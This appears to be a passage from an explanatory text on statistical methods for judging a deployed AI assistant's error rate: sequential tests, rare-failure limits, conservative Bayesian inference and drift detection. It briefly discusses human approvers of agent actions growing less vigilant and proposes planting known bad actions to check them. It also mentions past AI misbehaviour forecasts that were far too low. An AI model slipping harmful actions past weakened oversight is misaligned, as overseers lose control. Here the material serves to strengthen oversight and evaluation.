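The interval therefore contains every rate whose posterior density is more than a twentieth of its prior density. The next table compares it with the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion.

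| | Fixed-sample 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1.7% to 7.0% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Week 2 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 1.2% to 6.1% |
| Week 3 | 2.3% to 5.3% | 1.7% to 6.3% |

After week 3, the confidence sequence is 4.6 percentage points wide and the fixed-sample interval is 3.0. The extra width matters here because only the fixed-sample interval excludes 2%. The confidence sequence's guarantee covers all three weeks together, so the true rate should lie in all three of its weekly intervals. The company can therefore keep only their overlap, which lowers the upper end from 6.3% to 6.1%.

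The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, as long as the company fixed the prior before grading began. A bad prior makes the intervals wider. By contrast, the credible interval for the same data and prior runs from 2.1% to 4.7%, but it is only as trustworthy as the prior.

Simpler formulas exist, but they suit rare errors badly. Ramdas gives one for any independent measurements that lie between −1 and 1 and have the same average. After n of them, the interval extends on each side of the observed average by

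1.71 × √[(log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) ÷ n]

Rescaled for yes-or-no results, the formula gives an interval of 8.4 percentage points either way after 600 conversations. It has to hold for measurements that vary as much as a coin toss, so the interval is no narrower when errors are rare.

### Applications to language models

These methods suit benchmarks, because running a model on every question is expensive and evaluators would like to stop early. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly. The method uses the predictions to choose the next question and to set the bet, then updates them after each answer. Poor predictions make the confidence sequence narrow more slowly, but they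 don't invalidate it, because each prediction comes before the answer.

Hsu and Shekhar tested this on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro with five simulated new models. Some resembled the earlier models, which averaged 26% correct, while others were far more accurate or did poorly on different questions. Progress was slower when the new model was unlike the old ones. No way of choosing questions was best in every case, and picking them at random was often competitive. One reason is that a method that rarely picks certain questions must correct heavily when it does pick one, so it must keep its bets small. The evidence is preliminary, since each average in the five-model comparison comes from only 16 runs. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that the simplified algorithm in their experiments, which checks only a grid of possible accuracies, doesn't always have the exact guarantee.

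*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also chooses which questions to grade, but it gets its predictions from a smaller language model. It starts with a guess at the error on every question in a large pool, then tends to pick questions where the guess is likely to be wrong. Every remaining question keeps some chance of selection, and inverse-probability weights correct for the unequal chances. Grading stops when the 95% interval is 5 percentage points wide.

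| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Standard betting method | CELEUS without the small model | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The last three columns give the median number of graded questions. CELEUS needed 54–62% fewer than the standard method, which samples at random. Most of that reduction came from better accounting for the finite pool and the answers already seen. A version that did this without the small model or clever selection of questions needed 37–46% fewer than the standard method.

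Zhou and colleagues also tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups similar questions and updates the groups as results arrive. Cer-Eval uses the same data to form the groups and to compute the interval, much like the test that refitted its alternative to the tosses it was scoring. In a simulation designed to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although the intended limit was 5%. CELEUS's interval missed it 2.1% of the time.

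CELEUS would be less useful for the company's 2% claim. To extend its result from a pool of questions to the population they came from, it widens the interval by an amount that depends only on the pool's size. For a pool of 10,000 conversations, this adds about 1.5 percentage points on each side, even if graders check every conversation.

Rankings need more protection against error because every pair of models adds another chance of a false conclusion. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces SERPANT, which ranks models by people's choices between two answers. SERPANT keeps a separate e-process for each claim that one model is no better than another, and uses a tournament-style method to pick the next pair to compare. It limits the chance of ever making even one false statement about the ranking, so evaluators can stop collecting human judgments once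 the order is clear.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30–51% of runs. Khosravi and Huo explain that SERPANT keeps the error rate within 5% by dividing it equally among all ordered pairs. Six models form 30 such pairs, so each score has to reach 600 instead of 20. Their own method needs a smaller correction because it tests whole rankings. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, so a test doesn't have to allow for combinations that no ranking could produce. Their method applies when all models answer the same questions, whereas SERPANT works with pairwise votes.

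SERPANT may leave some models unranked relative to each other. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) aims for a complete ranking by building e-processes into a sorting algorithm.

### What the guarantee costs

A method that allows unlimited looks must require more evidence at each look. The next table compares four rules over the company's first three weeks, showing each rule's chance of a false alarm if the true error rate is exactly 2% and its chance of detecting a true rate of 4%.

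| Rule | Total errors that raise the alarm | False alarm at 2% | Detection at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One significance test after week 3 | 19 | 3.6% | 88% |
| Three planned tests | 9, 15 or 20 after weeks 1, 2 and 3 | 4.1% | 85% |
| Posterior probability above 95% | 9, 14 or 19 | 6.0% | 90% |
| E-process against 4%, score of 20 | 10, 16 or 22 | 1.6% | 73% |

The e-process would miss the problem in about 27% of cases, against 15% for the three planned tests. With the company's actual total of 21 errors, it is the only one of the four that raises no alarm. Its false alarm rate is well under 5% because the 5% allowance has to cover an unlimited number of looks, and three looks use only part of it. Holding back the rest is wasteful if the company is certain to stop after three weeks, but worthwhile if it intends to monitor the assistant for years.

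Tests that hold at every look can leave an evaluation without a firm conclusion. *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared ways of getting answers from Qwen2.5 models under a time limit, such as taking the model's first answer or generating several. Different methods came out ahead on different tasks and at different deadlines, but no comparison reached the score of 20 needed to certify a difference, and the highest final score was 3.675. The methods that came out ahead may really have been better, but there wasn't enough data to confirm it.

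The three planned tests in the table form a *group sequential design*, the usual approach in clinical trials. Designers decide beforehand when to look, or at least how quickly the looks may use up the permitted 5%. The table follows Pocock's approach, which makes each test about equally strict. O'Brien and Fleming's alternative is very strict early and close to an ordinary test at the end. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, give an early threshold of about four standard errors as an example. At a 2% error rate, the company would need 15 errors in week 1 for a result that improbable.

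Sokolova and colleagues object that such thresholds can delay stopping even when the early evidence is strong. They prefer to monitor the posterior, though they accept that researchers running a trial meant to confirm a treatment must still check its false alarm rate by simulation.

Group sequential designs suit a release test with a firm end date because they detect more for the same false alarm rate. But if the result after week 3 is unclear and the design has used up its 5% false alarm allowance, the company can't add a fourth test without breaking the guarantee on that rate. The company can keep grading if it uses an e-process instead. Seven errors in 200 conversations in week 4 would raise the score from 13.7 to 33 and set off the alarm.

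For rankings, a method that holds at every look can lose little power. At a single planned look halfway through a benchmark, Khosravi and Huo's method certified about as many differences between models as the strongest fixed-sample procedure.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Ville's inequality limits false alarms caused by chance, but it doesn't protect against wrong grades or a biased sample. For example, the LLM grader's false flags turn a true error rate of 2% into a reported 3.8%. If the company bet on 4% using those uncorrected grades, the score would typically reach 20 after about 480 conversations, even though the assistant is within its limit. An evaluator who graded mostly risky conversations would get a false alarm even sooner, and one who never graded them could miss a real breach indefinitely.

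The bets also have to be fair given everything that came before, and errors with a shared cause break this condition. If a broken tool produces six serious errors in a row, the score against 4% is multiplied by 64, which is enough to take it from 1 to well past 20. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that methods which treat every result as independent can certify false differences between models when results from the same dialogue are related. They instead group related results into blocks and make one bet on each block's average. The evaluator has to choose the blocks from knowledge of how the data arose, because a table of scores can't prove that results are independent. Even runs with different random seeds may share a cache or a grader's quirks.

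If the assistant gets worse partway through, an alarm is still valid, because the claim was that its rate would stay at or below 2%, but the alarm may come very late. While the rate is 2%, the gambler who bets on 4% keeps losing money, and after ten ordinary weeks typically has about three millionths of a dollar left. If the true rate then doubles to 4%, the score takes about ten more weeks to recover and reach 20. Change detectors avoid most of this delay by giving less weight to data from before the change, or ignoring it.

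## Judging failures too rare to count

The company's graders found 21 serious errors in 600 conversations, which is enough to estimate a rate. Suppose they also looked for advice that could kill someone and found none. The true rate might be zero, but it could also be one in 1,000, which would mean about ten such answers a week if the assistant has 10,000 conversations a week.

### What a clean record rules out

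If the failure rate is p and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an assistant has no failures in n conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 600 conversations without a failure, the limit is 0.5%. This means only that an assistant with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record.

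Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations with no failures, or 15 weeks of grading at 200 a week. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million, or almost 290 years. Having an LLM grade all 10,000 weekly conversations would cut this to about six years, but if it wrongly flagged 2% of the 3 million, people would have to check 60,000 false flags.

The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. For any count of zero, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also suggests asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the company's graders catch only half of the fatal advice, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

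The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this happening with side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. Regulatory guidance favours describing how common such a side effect is with 3/n, taken from the trials in which nobody had it. This can make a very rare side effect look much more common than it is.

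The company can check a clean record as often as it likes. Suppose it tests the claim that the assistant fails at least once in 1,000 conversations, using an e-process that bets everything on each conversation being clean. Any failure drops the score to zero, but without one it reaches 20 after 2,995 conversations, about the same number the rule of three requires. The guarantee covers only a run that starts with the first conversation. If the company restarts the count after every failure, even an assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations will eventually have a clean run of 3,000.

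### The RAND study of driverless cars

The best-known statement of the problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

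| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | For injuries | For crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is the same as for human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

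The first row applies the rule of three. The second figure is much larger because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths. The third allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

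Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that self-driving cars would cause few enough deaths and injuries. They called for other kinds of evidence, such as simulation, and for regulations designed to change as evidence came in. They also noted that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

The size of the fleet was arbitrary. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This makes the test more feasible, but those cars would be in ordinary use, and at human drivers' fatality rate about 96 people would die during the test.

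An AI assistant can have millions of conversations much sooner than a test fleet can drive billions of miles. The bottleneck for the company is finding out which conversations went wrong.

### Why the prior matters more when nothing fails

Bayes' rule can also use evidence from before the test, but its answer depends heavily on the prior when the test finds no failures. The next table shows the probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, before and after 1,000 conversations without a failure.

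| Prior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 63% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2% | 84% |
| Weak expectation of one in 1,000, Beta(1, 999) | 63% | 86% |
| Firm expectation of one in 100, Beta(5, 495) | <0.1% | 2% |

The first two priors are common defaults, yet their results differ by 21 points. When there are no errors in n conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n with the flat prior and 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior. With 21 errors in 600 conversations, the two priors give almost the same average rate, 3.7% and 3.6%. With no errors in 1,000, the average from the flat prior is twice the average from the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also points out that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never happened, and recommends a prior based on what people actually know.

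People rarely know enough to draw a whole curve. An engineer might be able to defend the claim "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000". But a Beta distribution that fits this claim also specifies the probability that the rate is between one in 2,000 and one in 1,000, and the engineer may have no evidence about that.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the beliefs that someone can justify. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least favourable posterior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to records that contain failures and applies it to driverless cars. It also covers the move to a new version or city, which requires a further belief about how the new setting compares with the old one.

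Suppose the company has a goal of at most one failure in 10,000 conversations and wants to show that the rate is below a looser limit of one in 1,000. Before the test it is 90% confident that the assistant meets the goal. It then grades 1,000 conversations and finds no failures. Infinitely many priors put 90% of their probability at or below one in 10,000 and the other 10% above it. The least favourable one can be found in three steps:

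1. The favourable 90% should get as little support from the clean record as possible. A clean record is least likely at the highest rate in this range, so all of the 90% goes at exactly one in 10,000.
2. None of the other 10% should help the company. Any of it between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 would count as meeting the limit, so all of it goes above one in 1,000.
3. The clean record should do as little as possible to rule out this 10%. Very bad assistants would almost certainly have failed during the test, so the 10% goes just above one in 1,000.

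The worst case therefore has only two possible rates. Write c for the prior confidence, g for the goal, L for the limit and n for the number of clean cases. Bayes' rule then gives

lowest confidence that the rate is below L = c(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ]

An assistant at the goal has a 90.5% chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without a failure, and one at the limit has a 36.8% chance. The formula gives

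(0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%

Anyone who holds the 90% belief and accepts that the conversations are independent should be at least 95.7% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, whatever the rest of their prior.

The number of clean conversations needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on c. It is about 830 if the company starts 90% confident, 3,270 if it starts at 50%, and 5,710 if it starts at 10%. The rule of three requires about 3,000, so the conservative method sometimes needs fewer conversations. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, using a goal of 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. To reach 95% confidence that the cars were at least as safe as people, they calculated that the cars would need to drive 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence in the goal was 90%, and 476 million if it was 10%. The RAND study's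 figure was 275 million.

The savings come from comparing two different kinds of figure. The RAND figure is a confidence limit, while the conservative Bayesian figure is a degree of belief that already includes the prior confidence.

The method also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, however many clean conversations the company collects, because the company's belief is compatible with the assistant being exactly at its goal. To make that claim, the company would need a separate belief about lower rates.

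### What one failure does

When failures occur, the calculation also requires a belief about the lowest possible failure rate. For cars, Zhao and colleagues used one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Suppose the company decides that no assistant could fail less often than once in a million conversations. If its 1,000 conversations had included one failure, the guaranteed confidence would have been 2.4% instead of 95.7%.

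The drop is so large because the worst case changes. The company never said how far below one in 10,000 the failure rate might be, so the worst case can now put the favourable 90% at one in a million. A failure in 1,000 conversations would be very unlikely at that rate and is far more likely at a rate of one in 1,000. To get back to 95%, the company would need about 7,700 conversations in total with only that one failure.

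This is very harsh. If the company could show that the favourable 90% belonged at one in 10,000, the confidence after the failure would be 69%. The method treats anything the company leaves unspecified as unfavourable, so evidence about how good the assistant might be becomes surprisingly valuable after a failure.

### When caution makes the result optimistic

An evaluator who tries to be cautious by assuming that if the assistant misses its goal, it misses badly, instead of working through the whole calculation, can end up overconfident. Suppose the evaluator places the doubtful 10% at a failure rate of about 1% instead of one in 1,000. After 100 clean conversations, the evaluator's confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 is 96%, but the true worst case is 91%. Assuming the higher failure rate raises the confidence because 100 clean conversations count heavily against a rate of 1%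 and hardly at all against one in 1,000.

The pessimistic assumption is right for a different question: what is the highest average failure rate that fits the company's beliefs? After 100 clean conversations, the worst case for this question puts the doubtful 10% at about 1%, which gives an average of 4.9 failures in 10,000. Putting it at one in 1,000 would give only 1.8. Zhao and colleagues show that no single prior is the worst case for every question, and that using the worst case from another question can only make the answer too optimistic.

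Upper limits cause similar problems when people reuse them in later decisions, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose the old version of the assistant had no failures in 300 conversations and the company records its failure rate as 1%, the upper limit. If a new version then has a measured rate of 0.5%, it looks like an improvement, even though the old version may have been far safer.

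### Why fewer driver takeovers don't establish safety

When the failure that matters is too rare to count, evaluators can count something more common, but that count may not be a good measure of safety. During road tests, a safety driver takes over when the car gets into trouble or the driver thinks it might. California and other authorities have required companies to report these takeovers, and the number per mile has tended to fall. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data. They found the models useful for planning tests but warned against treating takeovers per mile as a measure of safety.

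Takeovers depend on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without an accident. They can also become less vigilant as the car improves. Suppose dangerous situations fall from 100 to 50 per million miles, while drivers who now trust the car more catch 96% of them instead of 99%. Takeovers fall from 99 to 48, but the number of dangers drivers miss rises from 1 to 2. A company judged on takeovers also has a reason to discourage them, whether or not this makes the car safer.

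Zhao and colleagues also object that a trend over many software updates is an average, and any one update can make the car worse. This objection would apply even if takeovers measured danger perfectly. The forecast that matters for safety is the one for the version now on the road, but if the latest update made that version worse, the trend won't show it until failures start to occur.

Both objections also apply to an AI agent whose actions a person must approve. If the person rejects fewer actions each month, the agent may be improving or the person may be reading less carefully. Planting some known bad actions among the real ones would help show which is happening.

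### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

A company may know how many failures its system had but not what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how much this matters, using the example of a safety monitor that can intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. The paper compares an assessor whose log gives only the total number of failures with one whose log also gives their types.

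Both assessors need the same amount of evidence if there have been no failures, but after one failure the amounts can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. The assessor with the detailed log then needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, around a thousand times as many as the assessor with the coarse log.

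In another version, the assessor with the detailed log could never regain confidence in the monitor. That assessor had set a minimum rate for all failures together but not for each type, which left room for the belief that a good monitor never intervenes wrongly. Under that belief, a monitor that has intervened wrongly even once can't be good, whatever its later record.

The assessor with the coarse log ends up more confident, despite having less information, because their analysis leaves out a question. A worst-case guarantee applies only to the evidence and model used to calculate it. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types calculate the result for every possible combination and use the lowest.

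The figures are mathematical results for an illustrative target of about one failure in 9 billion decisions, and the gap is much smaller for ordinary targets. Suppose the company's fatal advice comes in two types, each with a lowest possible rate of one in 2 million. After one failure, the company would need a record of about 9,300 conversations if it knew the type, compared with 7,700 if it ignored the type.

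Salako and Muhammad's other result is more worrying for an AI assistant. All the calculations so far assume that failures are independent. If the assessor doubts this even a little, the guaranteed confidence first rises as clean cases accumulate, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. If failures cluster, a system with a high overall failure rate can go a very long time without one, for example while conditions stay easy. Even a good system should fail occasionally, so a long enough clean record starts to look more like a lucky stretch for a bad system. The more confident the assessor is in independence and in the engineering goal, the later the fall comes.

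This is a worst case, and few people would lose confidence in a system because it kept working. But it is another reason for the company to spread its grading widely.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

The company needs a basis for the 90% in its calculation. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, then ask what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of dangerous faults. Salako and Muhammad add formal methods for turning expert judgment into probabilities, which analysts have used to assess the risks of nuclear power plants. These methods make the judgment easier to inspect, but they can't make up for evidence the experts lack.

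A general-purpose AI system has a comparable backup for only some of its failures. The company can cap the assistant's refunds at $100 in the payment software, and engineers can test those few lines of code thoroughly. But no program that simple can recognise fatal medical advice in every form it might take. An LLM that screens the answers may help, but its own failure rate is uncertain, and it may fail on the same cases as the assistant.

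Past forecasts, such as OpenAI's pre-release predictions of misbehaviour, are another possible source, although one of those predictions was 21 times too low. With many such records, a developer could work out how often a forecast of one in 10,000 is right. One company's record is weak support for 90% confidence, particularly for a failure that nobody has observed.

Evidence from one use of a model may also be a poor guide to its reliability in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply sets of priors to general-purpose models and report the resulting range of posteriors. They divide tasks into domains such as law and coding, and weight each domain by how often people use the model for it. The same model can therefore have a different reliability for each group of users.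 The method assumes that every task is independent and starts in a fresh session, so it excludes long conversations and agents that carry information from one task to the next, both of which are increasingly common.

A sceptic can fairly object that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior confidence. In the company's example, 1,000 clean conversations raised the confidence only from 90% to 95.7%. This multiplied the odds by about 2.5, from 9-to-1 to 22-to-1. The same conversations would raise a prior confidence of 50% to 71%, and one of 10% to 21%. Zhao and colleagues accept that very demanding safety claims need very strong prior beliefs, and that justifying such beliefs is an open problem.

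The objection is stronger against the company's 90% figure than against the method. An ordinary Beta prior would rely on beliefs just as much, but less visibly. With the conservative formula, a regulator can work backwards to find that, after 1,000 clean conversations, someone can be 95% confident that the assistant met its goal only if they were at least 88.5% confident beforehand. If the company can't justify starting at 88.5%, it needs more clean conversations, a looser limit or a safeguard that engineers can verify.

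## Detecting drift and updating a rate that moves

The company's posterior assumes that the assistant's error rate is constant. If the rate moves, a long record of old grades makes the change harder to detect.

### What can change

Suppose the overall error rate rises from 1.9% to 2.8%. Before the rise, 10% of conversations were risky and had a 10% error rate, while the other, ordinary conversations had a 1% error rate. The inputs may have changed. If risky conversations now make up 20% of traffic, the overall rate is 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%, although the assistant handles each kind of conversation as well as before. The relation between inputs and errors may also have changed. For example, a new refund law could make some of the assistant's standard answers wrong, which might double the error rate in ordinary conversations to 2% and again give 2.8% overall. Or someone may have changed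 the system by replacing the model's weights, editing the system prompt, updating the serving software or altering a tool.

The overall rate doesn't show whether the inputs, the system, the facts or the grader changed, and each change needs a different remedy. A change in the mix of inputs is the easiest to confirm, because the filter that flags risky conversations runs on all traffic and needs no graders. If the mix is stable, the company can resend the assistant a fixed set of old prompts. New kinds of answers suggest that the system has changed. If the answers are the same but graders now mark them wrong, either the facts or the grader has changed.

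Research on drift has mostly dealt with inputs and their correct labels. Xie points out that a deployed language model can also drift through the sources it retrieves, its tools, feedback from users, or the policy on what it should refuse. The company cannot control many of these changes, because a provider can alter a hosted model while customers keep using the same *endpoint*, the address their software uses to reach it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software components, which developers version, test and adopt deliberately.

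The company's own repairs also change the rate. Rao and colleagues report that a workshop attendee asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. If the company rewrites the prompt every time graders find a fault, its record mixes grades for many slightly different assistants.

### The danger of a long good record

Suppose the company starts with its Beta(2, 98) prior and finds 4 errors in 200 graded conversations (2%) each week for ten weeks. The posterior is then Beta(42, 2058). In week 11 the true rate jumps to 6%, so graders find about 12 errors a week. The posterior mean is 2.3% after one bad week and 3.1% after four, and it takes 11 weeks to pass 4%. If the good record had lasted a year, it would take 53 weeks to pass 4%.

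A simple remedy is to let old results fade. Each week the company keeps a fraction k of the weight of its earlier weekly results, then adds the new ones:

errors kept = k × errors kept last week + new errors

It does the same for clean conversations, and the posterior is Beta(2 + errors kept, 98 + clean conversations kept). With k = 0.8, results from three weeks ago count about half as much as this week's. The posterior mean now passes 4% in four weeks, no matter how long the good record was.

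The launch prior stays at full weight in this formula because, if it faded as well, the first parameter would shrink towards zero for any failure that graders had never seen, such as fatal advice. The posterior would then put almost all its probability on a failure rate near zero.

The price of discounting is an uncertainty that stops shrinking. The total weight of the weekly results levels off at

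200 ÷ (1 − k)

which is 1,000 conversations when k = 0.8. If the rate really does stay at 2%, the 95% credible interval settles at about 1.3% to 2.9% and is no narrower after ten years. Without discounting, it would run from 1.7% to 2.3% after one year. Keeping only half the old weight each week would bring the posterior mean past 4% in two weeks, but the interval would then settle at about 1.0% to 3.4%. The right fraction depends on how often the rate moves, which the company usually doesn't know.

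### A running total that never goes below zero

Discounting follows a change but doesn't announce one. The classic tool for raising an alarm is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection. It needs a normal rate and a bad rate to look for, here 2% and 6%. The company keeps a running score and changes it after every graded conversation:

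- For each serious error, it adds ln(0.06 ÷ 0.02), or about 1.10.
- For each clean conversation, it subtracts ln(0.98 ÷ 0.94), or about 0.042.
- If the score would fall below zero, it sets the score to zero.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen level, such as 5. Five errors in a row would trigger it, and so would eight errors within 98 conversations.

Apart from the floor at zero, the CUSUM score is the logarithm of a gambler's fortune in an e-process that bets on 6%. The floor has the same effect as topping the gambler up to $1 whenever a loss leaves less than that. Without it, the gambler would first have to win back any money lost during a long good spell. Ordinary conversations lower the score by about 0.019 each on average, so it is usually close to zero at the time of the jump and can start to climb at once. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*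 (2023) also describes the score as the strongest evidence for a change found by trying every possible starting point in the record.

After the jump, each conversation adds an average of

0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 ≈ 0.027

to the score. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain why the average delay is roughly the alarm level divided by this gain, which here is 5 ÷ 0.027, or about 190 conversations. The formula ignores the floor at zero, which stops early clean conversations from setting the score back. Allowing for that brings the average down to about 165, less than a week of grading.

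### False alarms against delay

Even if the assistant never changes, the score will eventually reach 5 and raise a false alarm. Unlike an e-process, a CUSUM therefore can't keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm low. Instead, the company chooses the average gap between false alarms. The next table gives this gap for three alarm levels, along with the average delay in detecting a jump to 6%.

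| Alarm level | Conversations between false alarms at 2% | Conversations needed to detect 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1,300 (6 or 7 weeks) | About 90 |
| 5 | About 11,000 (a year) | About 165 |
| 7 | About 83,000 (8 years) | About 240 |

Raising the level by 2 makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer but adds only about 75 conversations to the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why the delay grows with the logarithm of the spacing between false alarms. If false alarms must be γ cases apart on average, a detector has to gather about ln γ units of evidence before it stops, and each case after the change adds the same amount on average. In the paper, the detector looks for the point where a model starts to make things up in an answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) adds about 3.5 units. Each of the company's graded conversations adds only 0.027,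 so the company needs far more cases.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) states that with an alarm level of h, false alarms are at least eʰ cases apart on average. For a level of 5, that minimum is only 148 conversations, so the company would do better to estimate the actual spacing by simulation.

If cases are independent and the rates before and after the change are known, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM for a given spacing of false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee trace this result to Moustakides. In practice, nobody knows the new rate. If it jumps to 4% instead of 6%, the same detector takes about 460 conversations to detect the change. Errors that share a cause, such as a broken tool, also violate the independence assumption.

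The advantage of a CUSUM over simpler rules can be small. The company could investigate whenever a week contains 9 or more errors. This rule produces a false alarm about once in 50 weeks and catches a jump to 6% in the first week 85% of the time, which is nearly as good as a CUSUM with an alarm level of 5. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that rules that use only the latest measurements can be very slow to detect small changes. For a jump to 3%, the weekly rule takes 6.7 weeks on average, while a CUSUM tuned to 3% with equally frequent false alarms takes about five.

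The last time the score was at zero before the alarm is a good estimate of when the change happened. But the conversations since then overstate the new error rate, because the alarm goes off only after unusually many errors. In this example, the error rate in those conversations is always above 3.6%, even when the alarm is false. A fresh random sample gives a fairer estimate.

### The probability that a change has happened

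The Bayesian version of the problem gives a probability that the rate has already changed. It also needs an assumption about how often changes happen. Suppose the company expects the rate to jump to 6% about once a year, or once every 10,000 graded conversations, and currently puts the probability that it has already jumped at 1%.

Before the next grade arrives, the probability that the jump has happened rises slightly, to 1.01%, because it could happen at any moment. A serious error is three times as probable at a rate of 6% as at 2%, so by Bayes' rule, seeing one triples the odds and raises the probability to 3.0%. A clean conversation would have lowered it to 0.97%. The company raises the alarm when the probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev proved that a rule of this form has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

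In a simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of the measurements rose by one standard deviation at an unknown time. With a 0.56% probability of a false alarm, detection took 13.9 observations on average. Cutting that probability by a factor of 1,000 only doubled the delay, to 27.6 observations.

The 95% is only as reliable as the prior. If changes happen once in ten years instead of once a year, many more of the alarms will be false. A company with little history may prefer the CUSUM, which doesn't need a guess about how often changes happen.

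### Letting the rate move by steps

Error rates can also rise gradually or change several times. A *state-space model* handles this by letting the rate change between observations. Each week, the model widens the posterior to account for possible change since last week, then narrows it using the new grades. Discounting has much the same effect and is simpler.

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) uses a state-space model to keep a clinical prediction model up to date. The method changes the predictions themselves rather than an estimated error rate, but it also requires a choice about how quickly to discount old data. It adjusts the original model's risk score with a short formula, then uses each patient's outcome to update the formula's coefficients by Bayes' rule. One version, BLR, assumes that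 the best coefficients never change, while another, MarBLR, assumes that they have a small probability of jumping by a random amount at each step. With T steps there are 2ᵀ possible histories of jumps, so MarBLR has to approximate the posterior.

The paper derives limits on two kinds of harm from updating badly. A method that updates too readily can perform worse than the unchanged original model, and one that updates too slowly falls behind the best adjustments chosen in hindsight. For BLR, the limit on the average harm from over-updating shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. For MarBLR, part of that limit remains however much data arrive, because the method always allows for another jump. The discounted posterior has a similar drawback, in that its interval stops narrowing.

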